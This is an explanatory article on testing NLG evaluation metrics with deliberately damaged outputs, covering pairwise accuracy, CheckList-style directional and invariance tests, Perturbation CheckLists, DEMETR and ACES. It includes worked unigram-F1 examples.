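# Testing evaluation metrics with deliberately damaged outputs instead of human judgements

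## Testing a metric with a deliberately damaged output

An evaluation metric scores a text produced by a computer system, or picks the better of two such texts. Developers of systems for translation, summarisation, speech recognition and question answering depend on metrics because their systems produce far more text than anyone can read. These tasks also have no ordinary answer key. A sentence, for example, has many good translations, and no specification lists them all. A metric can therefore be wrong, so someone has to evaluate the metric itself, which is called meta-evaluation. The usual way is to compare the metric's scores with ratings from people. A cheaper way is to damage a text on purpose, for example by deleting a word or changing a number, and see whether the score goes down.

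### How metrics arrive at a score

Most metrics compare the output with a reference, which is a model answer written by a person. The oldest ones still in wide use count shared words. BLEU, from 2002, measures what share of the runs of consecutive words in the output also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE is a family of similar counts, common in summarisation. Its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. chrF counts runs of characters instead of words, so "walked" gets partial credit against "walking". All three give little or no credit for a synonym.

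BERTScore measures how similar words are instead of counting exact matches. A pretrained language model turns each word into a vector that depends on its context, and the metric pairs words in the output with words in the reference whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. BERTScore isn't trained to judge quality, but BLEURT and COMET are pretrained models that their developers tuned further to predict the scores people had given to earlier outputs. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter et al., 2022) sorts metrics by this degree of training and by whether they need a reference. A reference-free metric such as COMETKiwi compares a translation directly with the source sentence, which is harder but works when no one has written a reference.

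The newest family of metrics consists of LLM judges, large language models that are given a text and asked for a score or a preference. They need no special training. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has compared translation metrics since 2008, included twelve general-purpose models in its 2025 round, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. All twelve used the same prompt template, without worked examples (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

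### The usual check against human ratings

Suppose people have rated a set of outputs, and write h for the list of their ratings and s for the list of scores that a metric gives to the same outputs. The standard measure of the metric's quality is then the correlation

r = ρ(s, h),

where ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 when the metric puts the outputs in exactly the human order and is near 0 when the two orders have nothing to do with each other. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, give the range found in practice: about 0.4 for word-overlap metrics on summaries, and above 0.9 for trained metrics on translation between well-resourced languages.

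A metric's measured performance depends on the type of correlation used and on whether the metric has to rank whole systems by their average score or single outputs (called segments). Rank correlations ignore the size of the differences between scores. Pearson's correlation takes size into account, but it assumes a straight-line relation and a few outliers can distort it. In the 2025 round, GPT-4.1 shared first place at ranking systems but was in the eighteenth cluster at ranking segments, where chrF, a simple count of characters, was near the top. Lavie and colleagues had not expected this, since trained metrics had led in recent years. They suggest harder and longer source texts and a wider spread of languages as possible causes.

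All of this needs human ratings, which cost money. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a human evaluation for only half of the 30 language pairs open to participants. For those pairs, annotators rated only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, and a second set of ratings arrived too late for the full analysis. Fewer ratings are available outside translation. Eigler and colleagues list two public collections, RoSE for summaries (22,000 annotations) and MOCHA for question answering (40,000 judgements), both in English only.

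Ratings also go out of date. A metric that could distinguish between the weak systems of ten years ago may not distinguish between today's, so WMT collects new ratings every year. For WMT26 (2026), the organisers changed the annotation protocol again and planned baselines as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra. A good result on one kind of text also may not carry over to another. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on translations from chemistry, a domain the metrics had not been trained on, and found agreement of 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 among human annotators.

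People also disagree with each other. The annotators in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) chose the better of two speech recognition transcripts, and they were unanimous on 48% of the items, where random choice would have produced 25%. The study discarded the other items before testing any metric, which is sensible but leaves only the easier half. Current metrics struggle with close calls. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found that, on the 2025 WMT data, three leading translation metrics picked the translation people preferred in only 56 to 58% of pairs.

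One way to reduce the expense is to collect fewer human ratings and supplement them with a metric's scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares two systems by combining a small rated sample with the metric's scores on a much larger unrated one, correcting for the metric's bias. When the unrated sample is large, the share of human annotation saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the work. But the method still needs some human ratings, and a new task or a smaller language often has none.

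### Degraded pairs

Perturbation tests get their ordering from somewhere else. Let x be the input to a system, for instance a source sentence, and y the system's output. A perturbation is a controlled change to y, made by a rule, a person or a language model, and it yields a second text y'. Write μ*(x, y) for the true quality of the output, which nobody can observe, and μ(x, y) for the score that the metric under test gives it. The tester assumes that

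μ*(x, y) > μ*(x, y')

and checks whether

μ(x, y) > μ(x, y').

The original text y and its damaged version y' form a degraded pair. A metric's pairwise accuracy is the share of such pairs in which it scores y strictly higher than y'. The notation comes from *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (Deviyani and Diaz, 2025), which uses perturbations in place of human preferences. Ties count as failures, so if the perturbation swaps two words, a metric that counts single words and ignores their order has zero accuracy because it gives both versions the same score.

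This moves the human effort from rating thousands of outputs to designing a few perturbations, but the results now depend on the assumption in the first inequality. Deviyani and Diaz say only that it holds "with high probability", and their own examples show why the caution is needed. Asked to perturb the sentence "John said he did not like the cake she baked", a language model returned "John mentioned he didn't enjoy the cake she made", which is a paraphrase and hardly worse. Treating the second sentence as worse is a label error, and it penalises a metric that correctly gives both the same score. So even when a procedure is meant to damage a text, the result needs to be checked to confirm that it is worse.

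Judging how much worse y' is than y is harder than judging which is better. Pairwise accuracy doesn't require it, since it depends only on the order of two scores, but other designs do. Eigler and colleagues ask a language model to damage texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention, and then correlate a metric's scores with the levels. This assumes that level four on one text is worse than level two on another. Human annotation has no natural unit of harm either. One WMT protocol generally deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, while the organisers of WMT26 convert marked errors into scores using 2.5 and 10 points, so a major error counts as much as five minor ones under the first convention and four under the second.

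The test also assumes that the damage is realistic, meaning that systems make errors of this sort. If they don't, a metric can score perfectly on the test and still miss the faults its users will meet. A sentence with two random words swapped ("John he said did not like the cake she baked") is plainly worse than the original, so a metric should score it lower. But a translation system built on a modern language model may hardly ever write such a sentence. Lavie and colleagues mention needless verbosity and output in the wrong language among the newer faults of such systems, and word swaps produce neither. Deviyani and Diaz chose perturbations meant to resemble real errors, though they relied on their own judgement of which errors systems make.

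The method works where human ratings do not exist. *Auditing the Evaluators* (2026) applies it to financial commentaries in Portuguese, a task and language that earlier work had neglected. It adds small faults to texts written by specialists and uses the clean versions as references. This is convenient, but a metric that counts overlap then automatically gives the original full marks, so almost any edit lowers the score, even a harmless one. The test is more informative when the original and the reference are different texts.

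### One inserted "not"

A small calculation shows how little a correct ordering can mean. The reference is "It will rain on Monday in the north", which has eight words, and the metric is unigram overlap, measured by the F1 score. Precision is the number of single words that the output and the reference share, divided by the length of the output. Recall is the same number divided by the length of the reference. The F1 score combines the two and equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of both texts.

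| Text | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output y: "It will rain on Monday in northern areas" | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Perturbed y': "It will not rain on Monday in northern areas" | 6 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase: "Rain is expected on Monday in northern areas" | 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

Inserting "not" reverses the forecast and lowers the score by 0.04, from 0.75 to 0.71, so the metric passes. Recall alone would fail the test, because the insertion does not change it. The paraphrase in the last row means the same as the output but lowers the score by 0.25, about six times as much as the reversal.

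Inserting "not" is a directional test, where the score should fall, while the paraphrase is an invariance test, where the score should stay the same. Unigram F1 passes the directional test but badly fails the invariance test, so running only the directional test would make the metric look better than it is.

Reversing the meaning with one added word lowers F1 less in longer texts. An unmatched word lowers F1 by a fraction 1/(n + 1) of its value, where n is the total length of output and reference before the change. The drop is 1/17, or about 6%, for the two eight-word sentences above, but only about 0.3% for two paragraphs of 150 words. Adding "not" can even raise the score. Suppose the reference is "It will rain on Monday but not on Tuesday" and the output is "It will rain on Monday and stay dry on Tuesday". Putting "not" before "rain" in the output raises F1 from 0.74 to 0.80, because it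 matches the "not" that belongs to Tuesday in the reference.

### Where the idea came from

In *ORANGE*, Lin and Och (2004) looked for a way to avoid relying on human judgements, which they called inconsistent and very expensive. Correlations between metrics and human ratings were then based on very few data points. A Chinese–English evaluation from 2003, for example, had 919 sentences but only eight systems, and so eight data points. Which metric correlated better also depended on what the raters had judged. For adequacy (whether the translation carries the meaning), BLEU restricted to single words had a correlation of 0.86, against 0.66 for BLEU with runs of up to twelve words. For fluency, the version with longer runs did better, at 0.87 against 0.81.

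Lin and Och replaced human judgements with the assumption that human reference translations are usually better than machine output. For each of 872 Chinese sentences, a translation system produced its 1,024 best candidates. Lin and Och scored these candidates and four human references with the metric under test, then found where the references' average score would rank among the candidates. The metric's ORANGE score is the mean of that rank over all sentences, divided by the number of candidates plus one, so lower is better. A variant of ROUGE that counts ordered pairs of words did best at 19.7%, the best version of BLEU reached 22.9%, and an error rate that ignores word order came last at 36.8%. Even with the best metric, the references ranked 202nd on average.

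Lin and Och recognised that the assumption fails if machine translations are as good as the references, and they proposed checking a sample of the cases in which a machine candidate ranked above the references. They conjectured that such cases were rare with the systems of 2004. That conjecture would be harder to defend now. A degraded pair avoids the problem because it compares a text only with a damaged copy of itself, whoever wrote the original. It also isolates a cause, because y and y' differ in one known respect, whereas a reference and a machine translation differ in many.

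The terms "directional test" and "invariance test" come from work on models rather than metrics. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language systems by their behaviour, without looking inside them. The user lists capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and tests each with up to three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline should not alter the predicted sentiment, but Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 20.8% of such cases. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make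 the predicted sentiment more positive. The same service failed on 34.6% of the cases with added negative phrases, not counting shifts of up to 0.1 as failures.

Ribeiro and colleagues took the last two types from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where the tester does not know the right output for any single input but does know how two outputs should relate. Neither type needs labelled data. They suit metrics especially well because it is hard to tell whether a single metric score is right. Leiter and colleagues describe researchers who distrusted BERTScore because it gave 0.74 to a nonsensical output. But BERTScore typically uses only a narrow part of its scale, so 0.74 may have been a low score. A minimum functionality test would have to state the correct score for a text, and most metrics have no such score. It is easier to specify how two scores should relate. In 2021, Perturbation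 CheckLists applied this approach to metrics, with separate templates for each quality that a metric might measure.

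## Perturbation CheckLists, which damage one quality at a time

A translation can read smoothly but leave out half of the source, so human evaluations often collect separate ratings for criteria such as adequacy, fluency (whether the language is natural and correct) and coverage (whether a text mentions all the facts it should). In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), Sai, Dixit and colleagues tested metrics against such criteria using 34 templates, which are rules for changing a text. Apart from some invariance templates, each is meant to lower a text's quality on one criterion without affecting the others. The study covers 25 metrics, 18 criteria and six tasks: translation, summarisation, image captioning, dialogue, question generation and data-to-text generation, in which a system turns structured data into sentences.

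### Why one correlation is not enough

Sai and colleagues began with existing human ratings for the six tasks. They measured how closely the ratings on different criteria agreed using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation like Spearman's. Many of the correlations were low. In data-to-text generation, for example, fluency ratings correlated very weakly with coverage ratings.

This matters because developers of a new metric usually report only its correlation with human scores for overall quality. Suppose that fluency and coverage are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that overall quality is their average. A metric that measures fluency perfectly and ignores coverage then has a Pearson correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with overall quality. That is well above the 0.4 or so typical of word-overlap metrics on summaries, even though the metric would give the top score to a fluent text that left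 out every fact.

The real metrics did much worse than this imaginary one. Sai and colleagues obtained 271 correlations between a metric and a criterion, and 228 of them (84%) were below 0.3. The paper's three bands contain 228, 35 and 2 values, a total of only 265, but the six missing values could not change the overall result much. For most tasks, no metric correlated well with all the criteria. Pretraining a metric, or training it on human ratings, often helped.

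A good metric can still correlate poorly with human ratings if the ratings are noisy or the outputs are all about equally good. A low correlation also gives a developer little idea of what to fix. If a score does not change after a perturbation, the developer at least knows what the metric has missed.

### What the templates do

The table below illustrates several types of template with made-up sentences. Stop words are short, very common words such as "the" and "of".

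| Criterion | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Drop the stop words | The ferry leaves from the old harbour at noon | ferry leaves old harbour noon |
| Adequacy | Drop some of the content | The ferry leaves from the old harbour at noon | The ferry leaves at noon |
| Adequacy | Add a negation | The ferry leaves from the old harbour at noon | The ferry does not leave from the old harbour at noon |
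| Correctness | Change the gender | A woman is feeding a horse | A man is feeding a horse |
| None (invariance) | Reword without changing the meaning | The ferry isn't running today | The ferry is not running today |

The first four rows are directional tests and the last is an invariance test. Because the templates are tied to criteria, developers can select the ones that matter for their task. For example, someone evaluating captions for blind users may care more about a wrong object than a missing article.

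Sai and colleagues mostly perturbed human references rather than system outputs. References are plentiful in public datasets and usually good, which leaves ample room to make them worse. But the test then measures how a metric responds to the first error in a good text. A system's output often contains several errors already, and a metric may respond differently to one more. Also, as with the Portuguese financial commentaries, a metric that uses the intact text as its reference automatically gives that text a perfect score.

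### Comparing the size of the drop

Pairwise accuracy measures only whether the score falls. Sai and colleagues also wanted to know whether it falls by the right amount, so they asked 15 annotators how much they would lower their score for each kind of damage, on a scale from 0 to 10. The annotators rated 34 templates instead of individual outputs, which takes far less work than rating thousands of texts. The method still relies on people for the size of the expected drop, though the template determines its direction.

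Let h(y) be the human score of the original text y and h(y') the human score of the perturbed text y'. With μ for the metric's score, as before, the deviation of the metric is

D = [h(y') − h(y)] − [μ(x, y') − μ(x, y)].

The first bracket is the change in the human score and the second is the change in the metric's score. Both have to be on the same scale, so Sai and colleagues normalise all scores. If the deviation D is zero, the two scores changed by the same amount. If D is negative, the metric's score changed too little in response to the damage, and if D is positive, it changed too much.

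This example uses unigram F1, the word-overlap metric from the previous section. The original text is the reference itself, "It will rain on Monday in the north", so its F1 score is 1. The human changes are invented and correspond to penalties of 8, 5 and 0 out of 10.

| Perturbed text | Human change | Change in F1 | Deviation D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will not rain on Monday in the north" | −0.80 | −0.06 | −0.74 |
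| "rain Monday north" | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| "It is going to rain on Monday in the north" | 0 | −0.22 | +0.22 |

Pairwise accuracy would count the first row as a success because the score fell, but by deviation it is the worst result in the table. In the second row, the metric nearly matches the imaginary annotators, but only because the template happened to remove five of the eight words.

Using one penalty per template is crude, because the same rule can do very different amounts of harm. The formula uses the same change in human score whether "not" is added to the main clause of a weather warning, where it could be dangerous, or to a remark about last year's weather in the same text, where it may hardly matter. It is also debatable whether a metric with a single overall score should match a penalty for one quality. If fluency is only a third of overall quality, a large drop in fluency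 should lower the overall score much less, so a metric's seemingly weak response may be about right.

### Antonyms and negation

The clearest failures involved meaning. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore all reacted too little when a template replaced a word with its antonym or negated a sentence. (MoverScore is a relative of BERTScore that measures how far the output's word vectors would have to move to become those of the reference.) This did not surprise Leiter and colleagues, because BERT, the language model behind these metrics, may give antonyms similar vectors. BERT learns about words from their contexts, and "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts. BLEURT's extra training on human ratings did not remove the problem.

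The metrics also had different strengths. MoverScore, for example, handled jumbled words better than BERTScore, so it may be the better choice where fluency matters most. Such differences are hard to see in a single correlation, and showing them is probably the templates' most useful contribution for someone choosing between metrics.

A follow-up study, *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves* (Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2022), found the same weakness on negation. Koch and colleagues automatically negated the sentences in English news articles and compared the result with the original text. The average score after negation was 0.65 for NUBIA, another trained metric, and 0.77 for BLEURT. All the others, including BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEU, stayed between 0.81 and 0.86. BLEU doesn't represent meaning, and its score falls because the added or altered words break up some of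 the matching runs. BERTScore and MoverScore therefore reacted to a reversal of meaning about as weakly as a metric that cannot detect one. Their scores could have fallen much further, since both dropped to nearly zero when Koch and colleagues deleted almost all the words.

Koch and colleagues concede that, without human ratings, they do not know how far the scores should have dropped. Some of their perturbations may also not have worked as intended. Their negation function was experimental and might negate only one part of a long news sentence. The annotators' penalties in the CheckLists study are crude, but they do provide an estimate of how far scores should drop.

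For other kinds of damage, Koch and colleagues avoided the need for a target score by increasing the amount of damage. They deleted more and more words and expected the score to keep falling. NUBIA's score fell to 0.24 but then rose to 0.36 at the highest level, when only a few words were left. This rise is clearly wrong, even if we don't know the correct score for either text.

These results cover metrics that existed in 2021 or shortly after. Sai and colleagues could not test COMETKiwi or today's LLM judges, and there is no reason to assume that a recent metric handles antonyms as poorly as BERTScore does. Finding out requires running the templates again on the newer metrics.

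### Whether a template harms only one quality

The method depends on each template lowering one criterion and no other, which is hard to achieve. One template tests thoroughness, which for an image caption means mentioning everything important in the picture. Its example output is "A small playing with a red". The caption no longer names the objects, but it is also ungrammatical. A metric sensitive to grammar but not to content could therefore give it a lower score and appear to measure thoroughness. Sai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dropping words affects several criteria.

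Fluency templates can have the opposite problem. Many standard lists of stop words include "not", so a rule that deletes every word on such a list would turn "The trains are not running" into "trains running", which is ungrammatical and also reverses the meaning.

These overlaps make passes harder to interpret than failures. When a perturbation damages both grammar and content, a lower score does not show which kind of damage the metric detected, but a score that does not fall shows that it detected neither. The poor results on negation and antonyms are therefore among the study's more trustworthy findings, because these perturbations usually leave the grammar intact and the results were failures in any case.

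Sai and colleagues also applied the templates automatically without checking each output, so some perturbed texts may be no worse than the originals. For example, a rule that deletes adjectives would turn "a free gift" into "a gift", which many editors would prefer. Averaging over a whole template hides these mislabelled texts. Their share is unknown, so a small difference between two metrics on the same template is weak evidence that one is better.

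Later studies checked their perturbations more carefully. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) object that many of the 2021 perturbations change more than one aspect and that nobody verified them by hand. Their own dataset consists of manually verified pairs that differ in one respect. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended criterion-specific perturbations to LLM judges and asked 40 annotators which criteria each perturbation affected in a sample of texts. With detailed definitions of the criteria, the annotators' judgements matched the intended effects in up to 94.4% of cases. This suggests that perturbing one quality at a time is feasible, but that the perturbations need to be checked.

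### Score changes on different scales

The deviation formula subtracts a change in one score from a change in another, which makes sense only if a step of 0.1 means the same on both scales. Leiter and colleagues point out that it often doesn't. Some metrics' scores fall within a narrow part of their range, so all their changes are small and they look insensitive when compared with human penalties.

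BERTScore, with its narrow range, is the standard example. The paper that introduced the metric, *BERTScore* (2019), offers a correction. For each language and model, its authors paired a million random sentences that had little to do with each other and took the average score b as a baseline. The rescaled score is

R' = (R − b)/(1 − b),

where R is the raw score. Unrelated sentences now score about 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. Since the formula only shifts and stretches the scale, the ranking of texts stays the same.

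The deviation, which is the metric's drop minus the human drop, changes when the metric is rescaled. Suppose a raw score s is rescaled to (s − b)/(1 − b), with b = 0.85, and a perturbation lowers the raw score from 0.95 to 0.92. The raw drop is 0.03, but the rescaled score falls from 0.67 to 0.47, a drop of 0.20. If people lower their score by 0.50, the deviation is −0.47 on the raw scale and −0.30 on the rescaled one. The metric looks considerably better after rescaling, although rescaling adds no information about the text. Pairwise accuracy is the same on both scales.

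Other metrics behave like BERTScore. *IndicMT Eval* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2022), a later study of translation into five Indian languages, found that most metrics' scores covered only a small part of the available range, and that scores from embedding-based metrics, which compare vectors, bunched near the top.

Normalising all scores, as Sai and colleagues did in 2021, removes the crudest differences, but it requires choosing what counts as the bottom of each scale, and different choices give different deviations. Karpinska and colleagues divide each drop by the drop that the same metric shows for an empty translation. Any stretching of the scale cancels out because it affects both drops equally. But the ratio, which they call a rough estimate, depends heavily on how a metric scores an empty text, and most metrics do not accept one, so the researchers had to use a single full stop instead.

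Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, show that metrics for whole translation systems differ in both range and accuracy. Compared with BLEU, score differences between systems are about five times as large with COMET-20, the 2020 version of COMET, and only about a fifth as large with COMET-QE-21, a reference-free version. Multiplying each metric by a constant can't make these differences equivalent, because the metrics also differ in how often they are right. When one system has a large enough lead on COMETKiwi, people prefer that system nearly every time, but no lead on BLEU was large enough to match people's preferences 90% of the time.

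Kocmi and colleagues therefore matched the metrics by how often they agree with people, using 6,530 pairs of systems. A lead of 2.34 points in BLEU and a lead of 0.56 in COMET-22 both agree with the human preference about 80% of the time, so they count as equivalent. This equivalence depends on which systems are compared. A two-point lead in BLEU agrees with people about 90% of the time when one system is an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems are unrelated. Calculating the equivalence also requires a large collection of human ratings, which perturbation tests are supposed to make unnecessary.

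For most purposes, it is safer to rely on which of the two outputs scores higher and to treat the size of the drop as additional information about one metric. In tests by Karpinska and colleagues, most perturbations lowered BERTScore only slightly, yet it scored the original higher in 98.11% of the pairs. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), which concerns programs that play the part of a user when developers test an AI agent, reports both the share of cases in which the original scored higher than the damaged version and the average drop in score for each perturbation.

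## DEMETR, near-identical translation pairs graded by severity

A wrong date in a translated news report usually does more harm than a missing full stop, so a metric should deduct more for it. In the CheckLists study, annotators numerically rated the harm that each template does. Karpinska and colleagues instead graded errors as minor, major or critical when they built DEMETR in 2022. The dataset has about 31,000 English examples translated from ten languages and covers 35 kinds of perturbation. The two texts in each pair differ in a single respect, which makes them what linguists call a minimal pair. Karpinska and colleagues used the dataset to test 14 metrics.

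### From source sentence to minimal pair

Each example consists of a source sentence, a human reference translation, a machine translation, and a damaged copy of the machine translation. The source languages are French, Italian, Spanish, German, Czech, Polish, Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. For each language, Karpinska and colleagues sampled 100 sentences of 15 to 25 words, half from earlier WMT test sets and half from FLORES, a public collection of translated sentences. They avoided shorter sentences because these have fewer places for an error. They also checked each sentence and its reference by hand. For instance, they rejected one Japanese item because the reference gave Japan, rather than its main island Honshu, as the world's seventh largest island.

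Google Translate then translated the sentences. One result begins "Last month, a presidential committee recommended the resignation of the former CEP" (the CEP is Haiti's electoral council). The human reference has "a presidential commission recommended the prior CEP's resignation", which means the same. The researchers read every machine translation and edited or replaced those with critical errors. Smaller errors could stay because both translations in a pair contain them.

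The last step adds the error. For a critical error, a person changed "recommended" to "didn't recommend". For a much smaller error in the same sentence, a program changed "a presidential committee" to "an presidential committee", and a person checked the result.

Programs alone created some of the errors in DEMETR by repeating words, swapping neighbouring words and making the typographical changes, such as lowercasing a sentence. Programs also removed nouns and replaced names, but people checked those changes. People made the changes that needed more judgement, including negations, antonyms, wrong numbers and wrong tenses. GPT-3 suggested candidates for some of these, such as overly general words ("activities" for "ceremonies").

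When DEMETR changed a number in a translation, the new number had to be plausible. A month had to be between 1 and 12, and a new year could not create a contradiction such as "from 1940 to 1930". In a sentence about the Chinese consulate in Houston, 1979 became 1997, which few readers would notice without the source. Many sentences contain no number or gendered pronoun, so the number and pronoun errors have fewer pairs than the usual 1,000. Judging from the degrees of freedom in the study's significance tests, there are 372 pairs for wrong numbers and 113 for wrong pronouns.

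A minor error leaves the meaning easy to recover. A major error loses detail, as when "church" becomes "building". A critical error removes or falsifies important information in a way that readers cannot recognise. Of the 35 perturbations, 13 are minor, six are major, ten are critical, and two fall between minor and major. The other four are baselines: an empty translation, an unrelated translation, a translation with its words shuffled, and the human reference, which should score higher than the machine translation.

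### Pairwise accuracy in 2022

The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in per cent, of seven of the 14 metrics. PRISM uses a neural translation model to estimate how likely the output is as a paraphrase of the reference. COMET-QE and PRISM-QE work without a reference.

| Metric | Critical | Major | Minor | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3 | 83.4 | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| ROUGE-2 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 47.1 | 66.6 |
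| COMET | 96.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| BERTScore | 98.1 | 96.2 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| PRISM | 98.7 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| COMET-QE | 84.5 | 76.7 | 89.9 | 85.2 |
| PRISM-QE | 96.7 | 95.7 | 99.2 | 97.6 |

Ties count as failures, which hurts metrics that count shared words. In the sentence about the CEP, "committee" has no match in the reference, which has "commission". Replacing "committee" with any other word missing from the reference therefore leaves the BLEU and ROUGE-2 scores unchanged. On antonyms, BLEU's accuracy was 65.4% and ROUGE-2's was 57.7%, against 98.3% for BERTScore. ROUGE-2's accuracy on minor errors is probably low because common implementations lowercase the text and strip its punctuation before counting, so a missing capital or full stop doesn't change the score. BLEU's weakness here is specific to single pairs, since it passes in another design, which the next section describes.

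COMET's average accuracy was high, but it was weaker on numbers, at 80.4%. Karpinska and colleagues point out that Amrhein and Sennrich, who studied COMET by a different method, also found it insensitive to wrong numbers and names. COMET-QE did much worse, scoring close to chance both on wrong numbers (53.2%) and on translations unrelated to the source (about 50%). Removing the final punctuation mark raised the score it gave in 88% of cases.

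PRISM-QE also had no reference, yet it reached 99.5% on wrong numbers, so the lack of a reference does not fully explain these failures. It may explain some of COMET-QE's errors on pronouns, where accuracy was 61.9%. Languages such as Japanese, Spanish and Polish often omit the subject pronoun, so the source may not show whether the person is a man or a woman. The human reference does show this, but a metric that has only the source has no basis for preferring "he" to "she", and the pair is effectively mislabelled for that metric.

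### The sensitivity ratio

To compare the sizes of drops, Karpinska and colleagues used the ratio mentioned in the previous section, with an empty translation as the yardstick. With ∅ for the empty text, it is

z = [μ(x, y) − μ(x, y')] / [μ(x, y) − μ(x, ∅)].

A ratio of 0 means the score did not change, and a ratio of 1 means the error lowered the score as much as deleting the whole translation would. The metric's sensitivity to a type of error is the average ratio over all pairs with that type.

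The sentence about the CEP can serve as an example, with unigram F1 as the metric. The reference has 24 words. The calculation ignores capitals and punctuation and treats "CEP" and "CEP's" as different words.

| Text | Words | Shared with reference | F1 | Ratio z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 23 | 17 | 0.723 | |
| With "didn't recommend" | 24 | 16 | 0.667 | 0.08 |
| With "an presidential committee" | 23 | 16 | 0.681 | 0.06 |
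| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the negation, the ratio is (0.723 − 0.667)/(0.723 − 0), or about 0.08. Unigram F1 passes both tests, but it deducts nearly as much for a wrong article as for reversing the committee's recommendation.

BERTScore's averages on DEMETR rank minor errors above serious ones. Its ratio was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.067 for a wrong gender, but 0.26 for extra spaces around punctuation and 0.33 for a lowercased sentence. It penalised lowercasing more than seven times as heavily as a wrong number. Yet it scored the original higher in 98.9% of the pairs with a wrong number.

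These results are compatible because DEMETR counts any drop in score as a success, however small. Suppose one system gets a date wrong and another gets it right but writes everything in lower case. If BERTScore's drops are close to the averages above, it will rank the system with the wrong date higher, despite passing both directional tests. Developers usually compare translations with different faults, so this kind of mistake matters more to them than the near-perfect accuracy suggests.

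Such a result is likely because BERTScore averages over the words in a sentence, and a wrong number changes only one of about 20 words. The vectors for "1979" and "1997" are also probably close, like those of antonyms. Lowercasing can change many words at once. In one DEMETR sentence about US citizens in the Middle East, it alters six of the 16 words. The size of the drop then depends more on the amount of text changed than on the change in meaning.

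Other metrics had similar problems. Across the learned metrics, the ratio for a wrong number ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07. Repeating the last word of a sentence until it appeared four times, which counts as a minor error, gave ratios from 0.086 to 0.72. BERTScore, COMET and COMET-QE reacted more to this repetition than to a plausible extra word that changed the meaning, such as "power" before "plants". The severity grades may explain part of the mismatch, because a sentence that ends with the same word four times is easy to understand but looks broken, and many people would mark it down heavily.

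### Severity fixed by the type of error

DEMETR gives every error of one type the same grade, or the same range of grades, which is as crude as the single penalty per template in the CheckLists study. Some of the critical errors also do not fit the definition, which requires that readers cannot recognise them. Deleting a subject produced "His shows that the administration of hormones can accelerate", where a reader can guess that the missing word is something like "research". An antonym left a man unable to relieve "the pleasure" with medication, which is plainly a mistake for "the pain". In contrast, a reader could not detect the wrong year for the Houston consulate from the sentence alone. The critical group therefore mixes errors that mislead readers with errors that only puzzle them, and it may be right for a metric to treat the two differently. Grading each pair separately would solve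 this but would require new human ratings.

Every sentence also has only one reference. Karpinska and colleagues give lack of time as a reason, and BLEU was the only metric in the study that could use several. More references would probably help BLEU detect errors such as antonyms. If one of them contained "committee", replacing that word in the translation would lower the score instead of producing a tie.

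DEMETR's coverage is also limited. It consists of single sentences, mostly from news and informational texts, so it cannot include errors that appear only across sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person in an earlier sentence. All translations are into English, which has few word endings. A metric's accuracy on DEMETR is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges translations into Czech or Hindi, where wrong endings are a much larger source of error.

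### ACES and the challenge sets at WMT

A challenge set is a collection of difficult examples designed to reveal particular weaknesses. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) presents one with 68 types of error, nearly all of them concerning accuracy. Some are changes to a single word or character, while others can be detected only with knowledge of the surrounding text or of the world. A made-up example that requires such knowledge is "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big". A French translator has to know whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, because the French nouns have different genders.

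The follow-up paper *ACES* (2023) says such sets are meant to test whether a metric can tell a good translation from an incorrect one. Unlike in DEMETR, the two translations don't have to be nearly identical. This allows harder errors, but it also makes it harder to find the cause of a wrong score.

Amrhein and colleagues advised developers to combine metrics with different strengths, add information about particular languages, and rely more on the source and less on surface overlap with the reference. COMET-QE's results on DEMETR are a reason for caution about the last recommendation, because that metric relied on the source alone and missed nearly half of the wrong numbers. Researchers found similar gaps with other challenge sets. According to *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), strong metrics could still fail on names, dates, units of measurement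 and idioms in a German and English set built by Avramidis and Macketanz.

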